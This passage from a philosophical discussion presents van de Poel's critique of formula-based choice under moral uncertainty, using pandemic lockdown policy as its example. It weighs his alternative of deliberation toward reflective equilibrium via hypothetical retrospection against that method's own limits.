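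Besides the usual doubts about comparing theories, van de Poel objects that the formula does not justify decisions well to the people they affect. A government that closes schools and shops owes people its reasons. It could tell a bankrupt shopkeeper that it is protecting those most at risk, but saying that its calculation gave this option the highest score would be a poor answer. Defenders of the formula can reply that the government could explain the reasons behind the calculation, which are that it thinks protecting vulnerable people is probably what matters most and that these people have a great deal to lose. But van de Poel objects that once credences and stakes are combined into one total, nobody can see how much weight each reason had.

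He traces the trouble to two assumptions the formula shares with its rivals. One is that each theory should first rank the options, taking the uncertain facts into account, and that moral doubt should enter only at the end. The other is that exactly one theory is right, so credences in theories can represent all moral doubt. He thinks theories may instead complement each other by drawing attention to different reasons. People can also be unsure how to frame a problem, for example whether a lockdown is mainly about liberty or public health. And moral doubt can create new reasons, such as a reason to look for a policy that the government can reverse if it changes its mind.

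Van de Poel recommends deliberating toward coherence rather than following a fixed rule. The government would seek a reflective equilibrium that includes how it responds to its own doubts. One way to do this is the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's method of hypothetical retrospection, in which the government imagines how each policy might turn out and asks whether it could still accept having chosen it. Van de Poel would have it ask this from the standpoint of several moral theories and try to avoid results that are unacceptable under even one credible theory.

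This approach lets officials explain their decision in terms that citizens can dispute, without needing a precise exchange rate between liberty and health. It also makes officials more likely to think of options missing from the table, such as a two-week lockdown with a review at the end. However, once someone has thought of that option, the formula can include it too and can count the value of leaving time to learn more.

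Deliberation gives less guidance, and van de Poel does not claim to offer a complete alternative. A full lockdown may be unacceptable to a libertarian, and no lockdown to someone who puts vulnerable people first. He suggests that if every available option is unacceptable on some theory, the government might look for the least unacceptable one. But it would then have to judge whether the loss of liberty on one theory is worse than the neglect of the vulnerable on another, and this again requires a comparison across theories, if only a rough one. Officials can also doubt whether coherence is the right aim, so deliberation doesn't avoid the regress.

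Two governments with the same evidence and credences could deliberate carefully and still reach opposite policies, and the method might not show that either had made a mistake. The method also does not guarantee consistency over time. A cabinet that deliberated afresh each week could fall into Farah's trap and follow a series of policies that was worse than another available series on every theory it took seriously.
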